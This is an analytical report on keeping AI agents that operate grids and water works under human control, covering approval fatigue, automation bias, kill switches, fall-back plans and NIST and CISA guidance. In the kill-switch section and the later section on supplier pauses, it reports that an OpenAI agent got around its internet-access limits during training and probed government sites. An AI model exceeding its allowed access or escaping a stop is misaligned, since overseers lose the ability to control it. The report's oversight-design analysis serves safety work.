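Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped lower the voltage. These are large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the final report. Operators had disconnected some of the others minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. Reconnecting them required a person to decide and then switch, which took too long for events that moved this fast, according to a commentator for Science Media Centre Spain.

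Suppose an AI agent had noticed the voltage rise at 12:32:00 and immediately asked permission to connect the remaining reactors. An operator who took two minutes to review the request would have approved it at 12:34:00, 36 seconds after the collapse. She would also have had good reason to hesitate, because the voltage had been unsteady since about nine that morning and had just settled within its normal range.

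An AI adviser of the kind ERCOT hopes for could shorten the search for a remedy, but a person would still have to read the proposal and decide whether to approve it.

Automatic action wasn't enough in Spain either. The automatic schemes that disconnect customers in an emergency worked as designed, but their designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, so the schemes could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage. Automating a decision to avoid human delay helps only if someone has already worked out the right response.

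The panel recommends automatic control of the shunt reactors. People would still set the voltage at which a reactor connects, but months in advance, with time for studies and objections.

Earlier that day, events had moved slowly enough for human operators to manage them well. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes of oscillation. Spanish and French operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, and the oscillations died down. ENTSO-E judged these measures successful, but they also raised the voltage, which at that point stayed within the operating range. A reviewer looking at each step separately would probably have approved it, and would have been right to do so given what she knew.

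### Ninety minutes without alarms in Ohio

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people, developed much more slowly. The operators at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where it began, had an hour to act but did not know anything was wrong.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* recounts how the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled shortly after 14:14. Nothing alerted the operators. At 14:41 the computer running the software failed, and a back-up took over. The stalled program transferred to the back-up with everything else, and the back-up failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff restarted the main computer at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working.

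In the meantime, FirstEnergy was losing high-voltage lines to overgrown trees. Three failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, although none was carrying more than its rated load. At 15:42, an operator told the IT staff that the alarms were not working, almost an hour and a half after they had stopped. By about 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and it may already have been too late for that. The uncontrolled cascade began with the loss of another line at 16:06.

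The first of these line failures came an hour and a minute before the cascade, which left enough time for thirty reviews of two minutes each. Correct information was also available, because FirstEnergy's system generally kept collecting valid measurements although its alarms were not working. But the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well, so they had no reason to search the screens for trouble. When the neighbouring utility AEP rang at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, the operator dismissed the report because his own system showed nothing.

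Requiring approval would not have made an AI agent safer in this control room. If the agent had asked at 15:10 to take another line out of service for maintenance, an operator who saw no alarms could easily have said yes. An agent reading the raw measurements might instead have recognised the danger and asked to cut power to part of Cleveland. The same operator would have taken this for a malfunction and probably refused. Approval is only as reliable as the approver's knowledge of the plant, and a misinformed operator can block the one action that would have helped.

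MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability across the region, was also supposed to provide a second check on FirstEnergy's grid. Its software estimated the state of the grid and tested what would happen if another line failed. An analyst switched off the software's automatic schedule to fix a problem, forgot to switch it on again and went to lunch. Later the software could not reach a solution because its model still included a line that had failed, and an operator mistakenly confirmed that the line was in service. The tools were effectively unavailable from 12:15 until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

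The works can cheaply protect its operator from an alarm system that fails silently. The alarm program sends a signal every minute to a separate lamp, which goes out if the signals stop. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's was not. The gateway at the works could also reject approvals while the lamp is out.

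### Two hundred approvals a day

Chlorine dosing at the works is slower than a voltage collapse, so the operator has more time to review a change before approving it. Even if her screens are accurate, it is still difficult for her to stay attentive.

Reviewing 200 dose changes a day at two minutes each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Two minutes is enough to compare the proposed dose with the flow, the chlorine meter and the last few doses, but not to ring the supplier. The requests arrive day and night, so over three shifts each operator would spend about 2 hours and 13 minutes on them, in two-minute interruptions that leave little time for other work.

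If operators review 200 changes a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous, a dangerous change would come up about every 500 days. Five operators sharing the work would each see one about every seven years, after approving some 100,000 harmless changes.

People often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had 12 volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. People also miss more during long watches. Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching a clock hand for an occasional double jump missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

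A person reviewing an agent's orders sees the agent's answer, so she may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this tendency on 80 students in a simple flight simulation (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). Some of the students had an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it in 65% of cases, although their instruments contradicted it.

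Professionals also make these kinds of error, as Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found when they put 25 airline pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias* (1998). Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, which supports the argument that a named person should answer for each decision. But the difference came from the pilots' own sense of accountability, which a rule that somebody must click "approve" may not create.

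None of these people were plant operators approving an agent's orders, and "rare" in the picture search was still a thousand times more common than a dangerous dose, so the figures give at best a rough idea of how the operator would do. Suppose she misses 30% of dangerous orders, though she may miss more. Her PFD as a protective layer is then 0.3, too weak even for SIL 1. Her check would still reduce the 0.00032 overdoses a year that the works expected with the trip tested annually. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.000096, just under the owners' limit of 0.0001.

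Testing the trip every three months would work slightly better than having a person approve every dose, and it would add only three tests a year rather than about 2,400 hours of work. Approval also adds no protection if the reviewer judges the dose by the same faulty meter as the agent.

The reviewer will also refuse some harmless orders. If she does this only once in every 100 reviews, she will do it twice a day, or about 1,000 times for every dangerous order. Almost all her refusals will therefore be mistakes, which the agent's log will show and her manager will point out. She will very likely start to approve orders she would once have refused.

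The action check already refuses a setting of 10 mg/L at any hour. The operator is useful when an ordinary setting is unsafe because the situation is unusual. For example, 2.4 mg/L is acceptable on a normal day but dangerous if the tanker delivered a solution twice as strong as usual. The operator can catch this only if she knows about the delivery, which she will not learn from two minutes with a dosing screen.

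### Decisions worth a person's time

Approval works better when decisions are rare and slow, and when a mistake would be hard to undo. Running the delivery pumps outside their normal range is a good candidate, since a full tank takes hours to run low. If the agent asks for this three times a week and the operator spends 20 minutes on each request, she spends one hour a week on reviews, compared with more than 46 hours if she reviewed every dose. In 20 minutes she can look at the tank, call the fire brigade and ask why the town needs so much water.

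She can also approve a limit instead of a series of actions, so that she makes one decision and has time to understand it. During a burst main at night, she might let the agent run the pumps at up to 1,400 cubic metres an hour for the next three hours, as long as the tank stays above 2.5 m. The agent can then adjust the pumps as the situation changes, while the gateway enforces both conditions and the permission expires automatically.

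The permitted chlorine range is already a limit of this kind. Reconsidering the range every three months would take 32 hours if two engineers each spent two full days on it. Reviewing the individual doses over the same period would take about 600 hours. But a mistake in the range applies to all of the roughly 18,000 doses until the next review, so the engineers also have to consider unusual days, including those with stronger deliveries or low flow.

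The waterworks could require two people to approve the most serious changes. If each of them misses 30% of dangerous requests and they judge independently, both miss only 9%. But two people looking at the same screen are hardly independent, and each may assume that the other has checked. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that adding a second crew member did not reduce automation bias. A second approval is more reliably useful against an attacker or a dishonest employee, who then needs two people's logins. To catch honest mistakes as well, the second person should work from different evidence, such as a hand test of the water, and should decide before seeing the first person's verdict.

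Reviewing a random sample of doses afterwards can also reveal a persistent fault. Suppose an update makes 5% of the agent's doses bad, though still within the permitted range. An engineer who examines ten random doses a day has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one bad dose on the first day (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40) and about a 97% chance within a week. Sampling at this rate would almost certainly miss a bad dose that occurred only once in 500 days, so it cannot replace the trip.

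At the works, the owners could divide the decisions like this.

| Decision | Human oversight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine from 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L | Two engineers approve the range every three months, and one of them examines ten doses a day | Too many doses to approve one by one |
| Delivery pumps within their normal range | The operator supervises and can interrupt | She has hours to notice a mistake |
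| Delivery pumps outside that range | The operator approves a temporary limit | Rare, and slow enough for a proper review |
| A new trip limit or alarm setting | Two people approve, from separate evidence | A mistake can stay hidden until the next emergency |
| Stopping the doser when chlorine is too high | Nobody approves it beforehand, and engineers review it afterwards | Waiting for a person would let the overdose reach the town |

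### What the reviewer has to see

An agent can write a fluent justification for any command, including a bad one. An operator who sees only that justification and an approval button cannot judge whether the command is safe.

Suppose the agent asks to run the pumps at 1,400 cubic metres an hour. The operator needs to see the current rate next to the proposed one, the predicted tank level for the next few hours, and the latest time at which she could reverse the decision. She also needs the tank level from a gauge that the agent does not use, with the time of the reading. Without the time, she could mistake an old reading for a current one. At FirstEnergy, some paper charts kept scrolling after the computers failed, and each pen drew a flat line at the last valid value.

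The approval screen should list the documents the agent read before making the request. If one of them is a supplier's report that recommends a pumping rate, the person approving the request should ring the supplier on a number that did not come from the report. The screen should also show other recent requests, because steps that are sensible individually can be harmful in combination, as the measures against grid oscillations were in Spain.

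For rare decisions, the software could ask the operator for her own figure before it reveals the agent's. If she would pump 1,100 and the agent proposes 1,400, she can look into the difference before approving. If she sees 1,400 first, she is likely to start from that number and look for reasons to accept it. Asking for her figure first takes longer, which is another reason to ask for approval only a few times a week.

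The human operator also needs a workable way to refuse the agent's requests. If refusing would leave the pumps without a command while the town runs short of water, she will feel pressure to approve. The approval screen should therefore show what the back-up controller would do if she refused, and a request that nobody answers should expire without taking effect.

The owners can also measure how well the reviewers catch bad requests. Airports insert fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage to test and train their screeners. The works could mix false requests with the real ones, provided the gateway can never pass a false request to the equipment. If the reviewers catch all of 20 false requests, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is 3/20, or 15%. If they miss six, approval is stopping about 70% of bad requests of that kind. The owners can then decide whether the other safeguards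 can handle the rest.

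## Stopping the agent and keeping the service running

An operator who has refused several strange requests from the agent in one hour may decide to switch it off. Vendors often call the button for this a "kill switch", but people also use that name for blocking the agent's commands and for bringing the plant to a safe state.

Suppose the agent at the water works is running the delivery pumps at 1,200 cubic metres an hour when debris blocks part of the river intake and the inflow drops to 700. If the operator ends the agent's program, or leaves it running but sets the gateway to block its commands, the pumps keep running at 1,200, the last set point their controller received. The tank drains until a person or a simpler controller sets a lower rate.

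Ending the program may also fail to stop the agent completely. Sub-agents it started may still be running, and if the model runs in a vendor's data centre, the owner depends on the vendor to stop it. Blocking commands at the gateway is more dependable, because the gateway is on the owner's premises and every command must pass through it. The operator's button should therefore act on the gateway first. CISA similarly advises owners to specify when AI features can be disabled, with the operator in control.

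The owners also need to test the button. In September 2026 an agent at OpenAI got around the limits on its internet access during a training run. The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. In two and a half hours, the agent at the works would change the chlorine dose about 20 times, and a tank losing half a metre an hour would fall from 3 m to 1.75 m.

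### Safe states for trains, grids and water supplies

A safe state is a condition of the plant in which the hazard is absent or controlled. For a train, this usually means standing still. The traditional air brake is fail-safe, which means a failure itself brings the system to its safe state. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so if a hose bursts or the train splits, the pressure drops and the brakes go on.

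Stopping is not always the safest option, even for a train. When a lorry caught fire on a shuttle train in the Channel Tunnel in 1996, the emergency plan was to keep driving and deal with the fire outside the tunnel. But the driver stopped under the sea because of a fault warning, and smoke surrounded the front of the train, though everyone survived.

A power grid has no safe equivalent of braking to a stop. Opening every breaker would protect the equipment but black out the country. Restarting would also be slow, because most power stations need outside electricity to run their own pumps and fans before they can generate any. If a water utility's pumps stop, hospitals and fire hydrants lose their supply, and dirty groundwater can seep into the mains through cracks as the pressure falls. Customers may have to boil their water for days after the pumps restart.

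Critical infrastructure needs to keep running after a failure. A fail-operational system keeps doing its whole job, usually because a backup component takes over. The N−1 criterion requires a power grid to do this after losing any one component. Graceful degradation means continuing with a reduced service. For example, automatic schemes disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest. CISA wants AI systems in operational technology (OT) to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations".

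The right response depends on the hazard as well as the plant. The chlorine trip at the works is fail-safe and cuts off the water, because a town is better off without water for an hour than with poisoned water. Losing the agent is much less serious and does not justify cutting the supply.

### Three hours at the tank

Suppose the tank is at 3 m when the agent stops, with 1,200 cubic metres an hour going out and 700 coming in. The level falls by half a metre an hour and reaches the 1.5 m minimum in three hours. The table compares this case with other things the pumps could do. It leaves out the gateway's action check, which would start to reduce pumping at 2.5 m if it were still working.

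| Pumps after the agent stops | Tank level | Supply to the town |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 1,200 m³ an hour | Falls 0.5 m an hour and reaches the minimum after 3 hours | Normal until then |
| Drop to 900 m³ an hour | Falls 0.2 m an hour and reaches the minimum after 7.5 hours | Reduced |
| Match the inflow of 700 m³ an hour | Stays at 3 m | Heavily reduced |
| Stop | Rises 0.7 m an hour and overflows after 2 hours 51 minutes | None |

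Stopping the pumps is the worst choice, since it cuts off the town at once and later floods the site. The back-up controller would pump water out at the same rate as it flows in, which protects the reserve but leaves the town 500 cubic metres an hour short. On the night of a big fire, the owners might prefer to pump 900 cubic metres an hour. They have to choose the rate in advance, because the fall-back may begin when nobody is at the screen.

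Staff cannot use the whole three hours to solve the problem. If the supervisory system has failed along with the agent, an operator has to drive to the pumps. Suppose she needs 20 minutes to understand the alarm, 50 to drive there and 20 to set the pumps by hand. If the alarm sounds immediately, she finishes after 90 minutes, with the tank at 2.25 m. If nobody notices the failure for the first 90 minutes, she finishes just as the level reaches the minimum.

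### The fall-back in order

The fall-back is the planned return to conventional automation or manual operation when the agent is unavailable or not trusted. CISA wants every process that uses AI to have one, and wants owners to set the thresholds that trigger it. The agencies leave the design to the owner. At the works, the fall-back could go as follows.

Fall-back starts when a heartbeat is missed or a threshold is breached. A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. If the agent sends one every ten seconds, the gateway could act after three misses, but a network that drops out for half a minute once a week would then cause 52 needless fall-backs a year. The tank's level falls only about 4 cm in five minutes, so waiting that long is better here. A program can also keep sending heartbeats after the part that makes decisions has frozen.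 Each heartbeat should therefore include the time of the latest reading the agent used, so that the gateway can detect when that time stops advancing.

The thresholds cover an agent that is running but behaving badly. The gateway could start the fall-back when it has refused three orders in an hour, or when the tank level differs from the prediction by more than 5 cm in ten minutes. The operator can also start it with a button.

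Next, the gateway blocks the identities of the agent and all its sub-agents. The authorisation server also stops issuing tokens, but this alone is too slow because existing tokens can stay valid for up to five minutes. Staff end the program only after saving its logs and working memory, which investigators will need.

The works then has to hold or replace the agent's last settings. The agent may have stopped halfway through a plan, so its last orders may not make sense together. Fixed fall-back settings can also clash, even if each is harmless alone. At 1,200 cubic metres of water an hour, a dose of 2 mg/L takes 2,400 grams of chlorine an hour. If the doser keeps delivering that amount while the pumps slow to 700 cubic metres an hour, the concentration rises to 3.4 mg/L. This is still below the danger level, but it could set off the trip, which would stop the pumps and cut off the town's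 water. The doser's controller should instead hold the concentration at 2 mg/L and adjust its rate to the flow.

Conventional control also has to take over without a sudden change in output, which engineers call bumpless transfer. Many controllers use the sum of past errors to set their output. If such a controller stays switched on while the agent is in charge, the sum keeps growing because the controller can't correct the errors, and it may drive the pumps to full speed when it takes over. The usual remedy is to keep resetting the sum to match the pumps' actual rate, so that the controller starts from that rate. It then moves towards its own target at the permitted 100 cubic metres an hour every ten minutes. Going from 1,200 to 700 cubic metres an hour takes 50 minutes, during which the tank level falls by about 0.2 m.

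This back-up logic belongs in the pumps' own controller, with its own timer. If the gateway fails, the controller detects that no valid message has arrived for five minutes and takes over.

Staff need to know that the agent is off, why, what the pumps and doser are doing, and how long they have to act. They should also see the agent's last commands and any gauge that looks doubtful, because automation often hands over control when readings are least reliable. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the probes that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand with the same unreliable speed readings. They lost control, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

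The agent should return only when staff have found and fixed the cause, the tank is above 2.0 m and a named operator decides to reconnect it. After a stop for bad behaviour, it should not be reconnected automatically by a timer. The agent gets new credentials and starts from fresh readings, because the state of the plant has changed since it made its old plan. For the first day it should only recommend actions.

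### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

The attack on three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies on 23 December 2015 shows what manual operation requires. The intruders used the companies' own control software to open breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to the US government's alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). In *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (2016), Kim Zetter describes an operator who watched the cursor move across his screen and open breakers while his mouse had no effect.

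The intruders also tried to slow the repair. They erased computers, switched off the back-up power in two control centres and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not get through. They overwrote the software in devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, so operators could not close those breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The power came back within one to six hours.

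The control systems took far longer to recover. Zetter reports that more than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working, and staff had to operate breakers at 16 substations by hand. A fall-back plan therefore needs to cover more than the first night.

The quick restoration depended on breakers that people could work without a computer, and on enough crews who knew how. Zetter notes that many American power systems lack this manual back-up. The Ukrainian crews also had a relatively simple job, because the equipment was undamaged and a closed breaker stays closed. At the works, by contrast, somebody has to keep choosing a dose and watching the tank while the agent is out of service. An operator did this with two dose changes a day before the agent was installed, and people can do it again if the pumps and doser keep their hand controls and somebody still knows how to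 use them.

### Loss of skill and staff

CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The best evidence comes from aviation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

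If this carries over to a waterworks, the operator will remember how to turn a valve but may not know when to, or may trust a stuck gauge. Sixteen pilots are a small sample, and they were not working with an AI agent.

There is some evidence that using AI can weaken people's unaided skills, though it comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland did without AI, before and after their clinics began using it for some examinations. The share in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

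Even a skilled operator needs time to learn the state of the plant. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In half an hour, the tank's level falls by 0.25 m and hundreds of cubic metres of chlorinated water flow to the town, so the doser's controller has to work safely without the operator from the start.

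An owner can also lose the staff needed to run the works by hand. Doing so for 18 days, with one operator on each of three daily shifts, takes 54 shifts. Five operators would work about 11 each, which is close to a normal rota. If the owner had cut the team to two because the agent did most of the work, each would have to work 27 shifts in 18 days. The savings on wages would then depend on the agent never being out of service for more than a few days.

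### When the supplier withdraws the model

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls eighteen days later, on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. A select group of government-approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

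An agent that ran only on Fable 5 would have stopped on a Friday, with no notice and no date for the model's return. Buying the model through another cloud provider would not have helped. When Anthropic restored its own service, it still had to re-enable access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*.

The restored service also had a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which Anthropic had added to block more cybersecurity-related tasks. Anthropic warned that it would also flag some legitimate coding and debugging. A blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user is told. An agent at the works that wrote a short program to forecast demand could therefore get part of its plan from a model that the owners had never tested. Under the works' own rules, a new version of the agent starts again at "recommend" for chlorine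 dosing and stays there for six months. If the owners counted the new screening as a new version, the agent would spend six months at that level after an 18-day suspension.

A cautious owner might have avoided this, because the order covered only Anthropic's newest models, and an owner who tests each version for months would probably have been using an older one. Owners outside the United States have a further reason to worry, because the order was aimed at foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American customers might have kept the models while a European water works lost them. CISA warns owners that suppliers based abroad may have to follow their governments' directions, even against the customer's interests.

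OpenAI's pause in September 2026 sounded broader but seems to have affected customers much less. The company announced that it would halt training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and an agent that sends commands to a pump is using a tool, so a customer could have concluded that its service would stop. But NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says that training and internal use restarted on 1 October. That suggests the pause was internal, and none of the press accounts mentions a customer losing access. Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, and a later pause could affect customers.

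### One faulty update, many operators

A supplier can also stop many operators at once by accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches Windows computers for attacks. The computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows, but some were at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

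CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. As in Ukraine, people had to make repairs on site. Technicians had to start many of the other computers in a recovery mode and delete a file by hand.

The faulty file contained new detection rules, not a new version of the program, so customers who had chosen to delay new versions received it anyway. An AI agent's vendor could similarly surprise customers by changing a filter or the agent's standing instructions without changing the model's name. Owners should ask for control over these changes as well as over new models, and the vendor should try each change at a few sites before sending it to the rest.

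A fall-back plan that relies on staff from neighbouring water works can handle a local fault but not a shared one. If a hundred works lost their agent on the same morning, they could not borrow operators from one another, and the vendor's engineers would have to help all of them at once. The back-up controller should also run on different software from the agent and the gateway, because a single update could otherwise crash all three and leave the pumps at their last setting.

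### Local models, second suppliers and drills

The plant's owners could keep a model on their own computer, sign up a second supplier, or practise running the plant without an agent.

| Problem | Local model | Second supplier | Back-up controller and practised staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier suspends the model | Keeps working | Takes over if the owners have tested it | Take over |
| The internet connection fails | Keeps working | No help | Take over |
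| A faulty update arrives | Safe until the owners install it | Helps unless both use the faulty software | Take over |
| An intruder controls the agent's network | No help | No help | Take over if the controllers are intact |

CISA suggests asking vendors whether their products can run on the owner's premises or without constant access to the internet. Owners who run a model locally no longer depend on a distant company's decisions, but they have to maintain and protect the computer and decide when to replace the model. A model small enough for their budget may also be less capable than the one it replaces.

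A second supplier has to be ready before the first one fails. Signing up on the day of the emergency might be impossible, because the failed supplier's other customers would also be looking for a replacement. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because demand for GPT-6 Astra was straining its systems, as Osmonbekov reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026). That plan was for individual users, and a business contract might have been easier to get. The second supplier's model will make different mistakes, so the owners need separate evidence for it. They can collect some by having it read the gauges and propose doses every day without sending any, though they then pay for two models. Two suppliers in the same country could also fall under the same export order.

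The owners should start by practising without the agent, because this is the only one of these measures that helps with every problem in the table. A second model mainly preserves the agent's savings during a suspension, so for a works that can run by hand, its benefit is financial rather than a matter of safety.

The works could switch the agent off for one full day each month, losing about 3% of the agent's savings. Over a year, this would give 36 shifts without the agent, or about seven for each of five operators. Luo and colleagues ran their cooling plants on conventional control every other day during their tests, so frequent switching is practical at least for air conditioning.

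The early drills should have a full tank and a second operator present. Later ones can start at night, with the tank at 3 m and the agent halfway through a plan. Pilots' reasoning skills fade before their handling skills, so the drill should include a gauge that reads wrong and a dose that the operator has to work out herself. Twice a year, the staff should also work without the control-room screens, using the dial on the wall, the hand-held chlorine test and the controls on the pumps. The owners should record how long the operator took to notice that the agent had stopped and how low the tank fell. If she needed more than three hours to get the pumps under control, the agent should not run the tank down to 3 m until she can do it faster.

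## What NIST, the cyber agencies and the law ask for

The owners of the water works may one day have to show a regulator, an insurer or a court that they kept their agent under control. No standard yet exists for AI agents that operate infrastructure. The owners would have to rely on voluntary guidance on AI, much of it unfinished, and on binding rules for electricity, water and railways, written mostly with people and conventional automation in mind.

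### NIST's concept note of April 2026

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (January 2023) is a voluntary list of outcomes for organisations using AI to aim for. One is the ability to deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. The framework is meant equally for banks, hospitals and power stations, so it doesn't explain what deactivation involves at any of them.

A profile adapts the framework to one setting. A profile for infrastructure could add that the service must continue after someone turns off the AI. The owners of the works could then specify that the back-up controller must take over the pumps within five minutes.

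*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated 7 April, sets out NIST's plan for such a profile. It addresses sectors including energy, water and transportation, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The note lists eight examples of AI systems, each with features that can make it more trustworthy. The right-hand column of this table adds the nearest equivalent at the water works.

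| Example system | Features that improve trust | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that respond to cyber incidents | Tested and verified guardrails | An agent that blocks a stolen login |
| Plant monitoring | Resistance to manipulated input, and a watch for conditions outside the verified range | A model that looks for leaks |
| Deterministic diagnostic assistants | A list of the AI's components, and reasons that an auditor can trace | A program that explains why a pump vibrates |
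| Systems that predict and maintain stability, combining neural networks with physics and explicit rules | Performance guarantees that somebody can verify | A forecast of the tank level with the water balance built in |
| Autonomous robots and vehicles | Several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems, deterministic fail-safe controllers | A robot that inspects the mains |
| Digital twins for data centres | Continued operation in emergencies without overloading local utilities | None |
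| Optimisation systems | Graceful, visible degradation, with alerts to human supervisors | The agent that sets the pumps and the chlorine dose |
| Compliance and risk monitoring | Explanations, and a human in the loop | A program that compares the logs with the works' permits |

Only one example is described as an agent, and it defends computers. The dosing agent fits best under optimisation, where the note emphasises what happens when conditions turn bad.

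Sheh and Stanley also want the profile to address the sector's need for deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. They do not define these properties or describe how an owner could demonstrate them. The note sets no thresholds, such as a maximum rate of dangerous actions, and prescribes no interlock design. The profile does not exist yet, so vendors have no basis for advertising an agent as compliant with it.

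An owner can still work out what a design would probably need. Determinism is the hardest of the four properties to achieve with a language model. Developers can switch off the deliberate randomness, but small numerical differences between runs on shared hardware can still change an answer. The works could instead provide determinism after the model, at the gateway, where the action check always gives the same result for the same order, tank level and inflow. NIST might accept that, or it might decide that the model itself must be deterministic, which would exclude most agents of this kind.

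For explainability, the log of what the agent had read before each order could also record the rule under which the order was accepted, which would give an auditor something to check.

Graceful degradation and fail-safe operation can conflict. For example, the back-up controller keeps the pumps running, while the chlorine trip stops them. A useful profile would tell owners to choose between the two approaches for each hazard.

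### Where the profile stood in December 2026

NIST does not appear to have published a draft of its profile on AI in critical infrastructure by December 2026. *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* invites organisations from every sector to join a mailing list and a discussion channel. Sheh and Stanley ask them basic questions, such as what AI is used for in infrastructure and which existing policies need reinterpreting to make sense there.

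NIST is also revising the framework on which the profile is based, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). A notice on the framework cites one of the instructions in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions hardly affect pump control, but if the revision also rewords the outcomes on safety or deactivation, the profile will have to change too.

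An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, but NIST's new usage also includes a program that predicts when a bearing will wear out. NIST is updating its pages but has left earlier publications unchanged, so owners looking for guidance should search for both terms.

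A binding federal rule on AI in plants looks unlikely for now. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

### The December 2025 guidance for operational technology

The principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 are more useful to a plant owner because the agencies wrote them for operational technology (OT). They are also voluntary, and a disclaimer states that the document imposes no requirements and does not override existing law.

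The agencies want owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. At the water works, a conventional controller that adjusts the doser to the flow and the chlorine reading could make far more than 200 changes a day, and engineers have known for decades how to test such controllers. The owner would have to justify the agent by what that controller can't do, such as preparing for a storm or weighing power prices against the tank level.

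CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can present invented information as fact. The agencies don't define a safety decision. If the term covers every choice of dose, the agent can't dose at all, but if it covers only setting the permitted range and the trip limit, the agent can dose, provided that both hold when it is wrong.

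The agencies advise owners to limit active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays, but they stop short of telling owners to avoid it. Where an AI is changing control logic, they suggest having a person step in at points defined by safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. The works could apply the last of these to the river. While the water is clear, the agent would set doses within its range. When the river becomes muddy beyond a set value, the gateway would hold each order for an operator's approval. She would review perhaps 200 orders on a storm day, when she has the least time, and none on an ordinary day.

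CISA also prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent connection into the OT network. This suits an AI that only advises, since a one-way link can carry the gauge readings to it and a person can bring back its answer. An agent that sends commands needs some inbound access. The agencies mention brokered designs, in which an intermediary handles the exchange, and the gateway at the works is close to one. The gateway's tokens expire quickly, so the agent has no permanent access, but an intruder who controls the agent can still request a new token. The guidance on data flows therefore favours keeping the agent at "recommend".

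The data need protection because network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related documents stay useful to an attacker for years, and a model trained on process readings may retain traces of those readings. The owners could give a vendor's model the tank level but withhold the drawings of the chlorine trip, which it doesn't need for dosing.

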